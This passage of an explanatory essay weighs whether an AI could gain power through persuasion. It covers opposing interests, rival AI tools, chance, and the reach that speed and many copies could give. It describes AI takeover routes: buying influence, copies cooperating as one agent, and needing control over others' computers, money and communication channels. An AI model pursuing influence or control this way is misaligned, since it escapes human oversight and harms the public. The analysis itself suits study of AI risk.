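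Opposing interests are a stronger barrier. Someone who correctly believes an action will harm them has a reason to refuse, however well the speaker argues. A persuader can still mislead them about the consequences, as fraudsters do, or change the consequences by offering payment or making threats. Bostrom expects an AI that is good at earning money to use some of it to buy influence. This would give the AI power, but it depends on having resources rather than on being persuasive.

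Rival persuaders also limit influence. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI with its own plans would face people who have AI tools too. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. If two sides in a public debate have equally persuasive systems, much of their effect could cancel out. This protection works less well in private, where a listener may never hear the other side. It also depends on people's AI tools being nearly as capable as the system they face and working for their users.

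Chance may limit influence even more over the long term than in a single conversation. Barak and Edelman compare planning for a company or country to forecasting the weather, where better models help for some days ahead and then lose their advantage. If careers in politics and business depend on events that no one can predict, the low correlation between intelligence and high office partly reflects a limit that would apply to any mind. But a more capable mind might still react faster and better to unexpected events, just as a driver who can't predict the traffic an hour ahead still arrives by reacting to each car.

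### Speed, copies and access to people

A system can also gain influence without being more persuasive in each conversation. The total effect of a persuasion campaign is roughly

people reached × share who listen × average change in opinion × share of the change that lasts

A campaign that moves a million people by one point produces about 83 times as much total opinion change as one that moves a thousand people by 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each person. For mass persuasion, reaching more people may therefore matter more than being skilled at persuading them.

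Computers can hold many conversations at once. The professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Conversations in the first two experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, so 100,000 copies of a model running at once would complete 10,000 conversations in less than a minute and a half. Even if each copy were no more persuasive than an average canvasser, their combined effect could be very large.

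Human studies can't measure how much an AI's speed and ability to run many copies would add to its influence, because even the most intelligent person can hold only a few conversations at once. People who want to influence millions need television, a political party or many volunteers. Whether speed and copies count as intelligence depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom counts faster thinking and the combined work of many minds as forms of superintelligence, alongside better thinking. IQ differences between people most resemble differences in how well minds think, so they are a poor guide to what greater speed or numbers could achieve.

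However, running 100,000 copies of an AI system does not give it 100,000 willing listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues expect messaging services to keep checking users' identities, perhaps more strictly as AI becomes more powerful. People also have limited attention, so if many systems compete for the same audience, each may reach only a small part of it.

Copies of an AI may also have an advantage in the large-scale cooperation that Patel sees as the main source of power. Bostrom describes how fragile such cooperation can be among people. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 may then exclude the other 25, and so on. Fear of this discourages people from joining. An AI that acts as a single agent would not have this problem. Thousands of copies with the same goal could do the work of a large organization without having to win one another's loyalty.

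However, copies of the same model do not always share a goal. In the negotiation experiments, two copies bargained against each other when their instructions put them on opposite sides. Copies with different instructions and information might need contracts, supervision and checks, as employees do.

Patel expects AI to gain power mainly through automated companies that outcompete others in ordinary markets, rather than through one system outthinking everyone else. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Intelligence can thus make a society powerful without giving its intelligent members much power.

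The same may be true of AI systems and their owners. Developers and their customers decide how many copies run, whom the copies may contact and what they argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expect that persuasive AI could concentrate influence among the companies that build it, or among governments and businesses that can afford to use it most. To gain that influence for itself, an AI would first need control over computers, money and communication channels that belong to other people.
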